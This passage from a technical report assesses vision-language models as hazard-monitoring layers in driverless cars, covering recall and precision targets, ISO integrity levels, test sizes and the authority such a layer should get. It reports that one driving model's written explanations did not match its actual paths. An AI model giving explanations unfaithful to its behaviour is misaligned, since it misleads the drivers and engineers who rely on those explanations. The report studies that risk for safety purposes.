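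Runwal and colleagues hope to close the gap by training the model further, combining evidence from several frames, and adjusting the alarm threshold. Adjusting the threshold alone can't close it, because lowering the threshold adds alarms without removing any. The 16-bit model would still raise at least its present 84 false alarms on the video clips. At 90 per cent recall it would raise about 59 correct alarms, so its precision would be at most 41 per cent.

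Training on crash footage looks more promising. After Bhat and colleagues trained NVILA-8B this way, it would have met both accuracy targets on their test set, although recognising a collision that has already happened is easier than detecting a hazard beforehand.

The strictness of the precision target also depends on how common hazards are in the footage. In the video test, about one judgement in four involved a hazard, so a monitor with 90 per cent recall could flag 8 per cent of harmless windows and still reach 80 per cent precision. If only one window in 1,000 held a hazard, the monitor could flag only 0.02 per cent of harmless windows. With a new window every two seconds, that allows one false alarm in about two and a half hours of driving. A limit on false alarms per hour would be equally strict in both settings.

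The one-second target applies to each answer separately, but the analysis also requires several alarms in a row before the vehicle acts. The observer could therefore meet the target every time and still respond several seconds after the hazard appeared.

The integrity levels are debatable because the analysis doesn't give the three ratings behind each one, and the result depends on how engineers group the hazards. For a driverless car, missing hazards in general could score 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for difficulty of avoidance, which gives level D. Most drivers encounter a truck carrying traffic lights less than once a year, so that situation rates 1 for exposure. With the other two ratings unchanged, the total is 7, or level A, although a resulting crash could be just as deadly.

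A missed hazard with no underlying fault also fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262. That doesn't make the observer's low recall any safer, but it means engineers have to show that the finished model can recognise the hazard, not just that they followed a strict development process.

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a level D requirement between two components built to lower levels, for example two at level B. This could make an imperfect language layer acceptable beside a detector, but engineers have to show that the two are sufficiently independent, which is hard when both use the same camera.

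### How many hazards a test needs

The observer's 51 hits out of 66 on video give a 95 per cent confidence interval for recall of about 66 to 86 per cent, entirely below the target. If the true recall were 90 per cent, a result this poor would occur only about once in 500 tests.

This calculation treats the 66 judgements as independent, but windows from the same clip overlapped, so some may have shown the same hazard. If the 66 were 33 hazards judged twice, with the same answer each time, the interval would widen to about 61 to 88 per cent, which is still below 90.

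Showing that a system meets the target takes a different calculation. If a system's true recall is only 90 per cent, the probability that it finds *n* independent hazards without a miss is

P(no misses) = 0.9ⁿ

If detections are independent, a system with 90 per cent recall has a 0.9^*n* chance of finding all *n* hazards in a test. This chance first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 29, where it is 4.7 per cent. The smallest test that can demonstrate 90 per cent recall with 95 per cent confidence therefore has 29 hazards, and the system must find all of them. Larger tests can allow some misses.

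| Hazards in the test | Most it may miss | Chance of passing if true recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |
| 200 | 12 | About 80% |

The smallest test would wrongly fail a system with 95 per cent recall more than 75 per cent of the time. A developer who expects recall only slightly above the target should plan a test with about 200 hazards.

False alarms are easier to test, because harmless driving is plentiful. The developer would need about 13,000 harmless windows without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the observer flags no more than 0.02 per cent of them. That takes a little over seven hours of driving at one window every two seconds. False alarms tend to come in clusters, so the drive would have to be longer and cover many kinds of road.

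Rare hazards need their own test samples, because a good average can hide a complete failure on one type of hazard. Suppose 190 of the 200 hazards are ordinary and ten are flooded roads. A monitor that detected every ordinary hazard but missed every flooded road would still pass, with a 95% detection rate. The VLM check on a robot arm had a similar gap.

Testing ten types separately, with 29 hazards each, takes 290 hazards. A system with 99 per cent recall on every type would have only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 290. Using 61 hazards of each type and allowing two misses per type raises its chance of passing to 79 per cent, but the test then needs 610 hazards. The hazards must also come from different scenes, since 61 clips of one ball on one street come close to testing a single hazard.

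Collecting examples of rare hazards from traffic can take a very long time. A hazard that occurs once in 100,000 miles would turn up 29 times in 2.9 million miles. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about five days, but one test car driving 100 miles a day would need about 80 years. Smaller developers will have to stage or simulate most rare hazards and show that the model handles real ones the same way.

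Sampling by hazard type cannot cover hazards that nobody has thought of. Under ISO 21448, developers should reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A language layer is most appealing for the unknown ones, but its recall is also hardest to measure there. Developers can estimate that recall only by observing vehicles in use, which is one reason the UN rules require monitoring after a vehicle goes on sale.

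### How much authority to give the layer

The harm from an error depends on what the language layer is allowed to do. A developer could let it advise the driver, slow the car, veto a detection or steer.

| Authority | If it acts when it shouldn't | If it fails to act when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the driver | Distracts the driver, who may learn to ignore it | The driver may have been relying on a warning |
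| Slow the vehicle | May cause a collision from behind or block the road | The vehicle drives as it would without the layer |
| Veto a detection | The vehicle may hit something its detector had found | The vehicle brakes for a false detection |
| Steer | May send the vehicle into traffic or off the road | The vehicle may stay on a path into the hazard |

Advising the driver seems the safest use of a language layer when the driver is attentive and has time to check the advice. Checking it makes harm easier to avoid, which lowers the integrity level under ISO 26262. This reasoning doesn't apply to a driverless car.

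If the language layer can slow the car, the risk from a false alarm depends heavily on how hard the car brakes. A driver following 20 metres behind at 44 miles per hour, who needs 1.5 seconds to react, would hit the car if it suddenly braked at 7 metres per second squared, the limit on the Uber test vehicle. Even braking equally hard, the driver would need a gap of about 30 metres to avoid a collision. If the car instead slows at 2 metres per second squared and the driver brakes at 4, the gap shrinks by less than 5 metres. A layer with many false alarms might therefore be acceptable if it can only slow the car gently, but not if it can brake hard.

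When a language layer that can only slow the car misses a hazard, the rest of the driving system works as it would without the layer. Level D would therefore be stricter than the layer's role requires. Level D becomes appropriate if engineers relax another part of the system because the layer is there, for example by raising the detector's alarm threshold.

The most serious error a language layer can make is suppressing a true detection, because the vehicle had already found the hazard. In the earlier example, where both components had to flag a hazard, the layer's vetoes would raise missed hazards from 10 in 100 to about 31.

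A bad steering decision can be just as deadly, but other software may still stop it. Waymo's separate check, for example, can block a path that runs into a known obstacle. But if the language layer has deleted the obstacle from the object list, any later check that uses the same list will approve the path.

Developers still have a reason to want a veto, which would let the layer stop a car from braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard. They can limit the danger by never letting the layer delete a physical obstacle, as Lin and colleagues did for anything the vehicle's own detector had found. If they let it veto physical obstacles, they need a much larger test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the layer wrongly vetoes fewer than one true detection in 1,000, they need about 3,000 true detections with no wrong vetoes.

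Any component that directly controls steering must meet a demanding standard. iTeh's *May 2026* (2026) reports that a new ISO standard for steering without a mechanical link has five safety goals, each rated at level B or D, which address failures such as a car steering by itself.

### When people rely on explanations

Some language layers also generate explanations of their driving decisions. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* states that Alpamayo's explanations improve safety auditing and build trust. More trust makes people safer only if the explanations are accurate, but the direction stated in Alpamayo-1.5's text matched the side where its path ended no more often than expected by chance.

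Experiments outside driving show that an AI's explanations can mislead people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged reviews and answered law-school test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the decisions they made with its help.

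People trained in machine learning can still trust explanations of a model too much. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists using tools that explain machine-learning models. The data scientists often overtrusted the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. An engineer who reads a language model's fluent account of why a car braked could make the same mistake.

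The best evidence from a real car comes from CW-Net, which Kenny and colleagues (2024) built at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. CW-Net adds a layer of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", to the network that plans the car's path. The final stage of the planner has to work from these concepts, so a concept shown on the display helps produce the path. The system doesn't write free text.

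The display corrected two wrong beliefs. In one test, described by Tomov (2026) in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The car still stopped after researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

In the other case, which involved a cyclist, the planner chose a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency system stopped the car, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Because the car stopped every time, the safety driver had assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. A fluent but false explanation, such as "stopping for the cyclist", would have confirmed the driver's mistake.

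In a larger online study using driving situations from Las Vegas, the explanations also helped people without specialist training predict what a car would do. This is good evidence that accurate explanations improve understanding. The experiments did not measure over-reliance, which would require giving people some wrong explanations and recording whether they noticed. The results also don't justify free-text explanations from a driving VLA, because its path may depend only weakly on what it writes.

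A test could compare three groups of drivers, who would get no explanations, accurate explanations, or a mix of accurate and wrong ones. If the third group took over later than the first when the car made a mistake, the explanations would be adding risk. In a similar test, engineers could diagnose recorded failures with known causes, some with the model's text and some without it. Researchers would count how often a convincing but wrong explanation led the engineers to the wrong repair.
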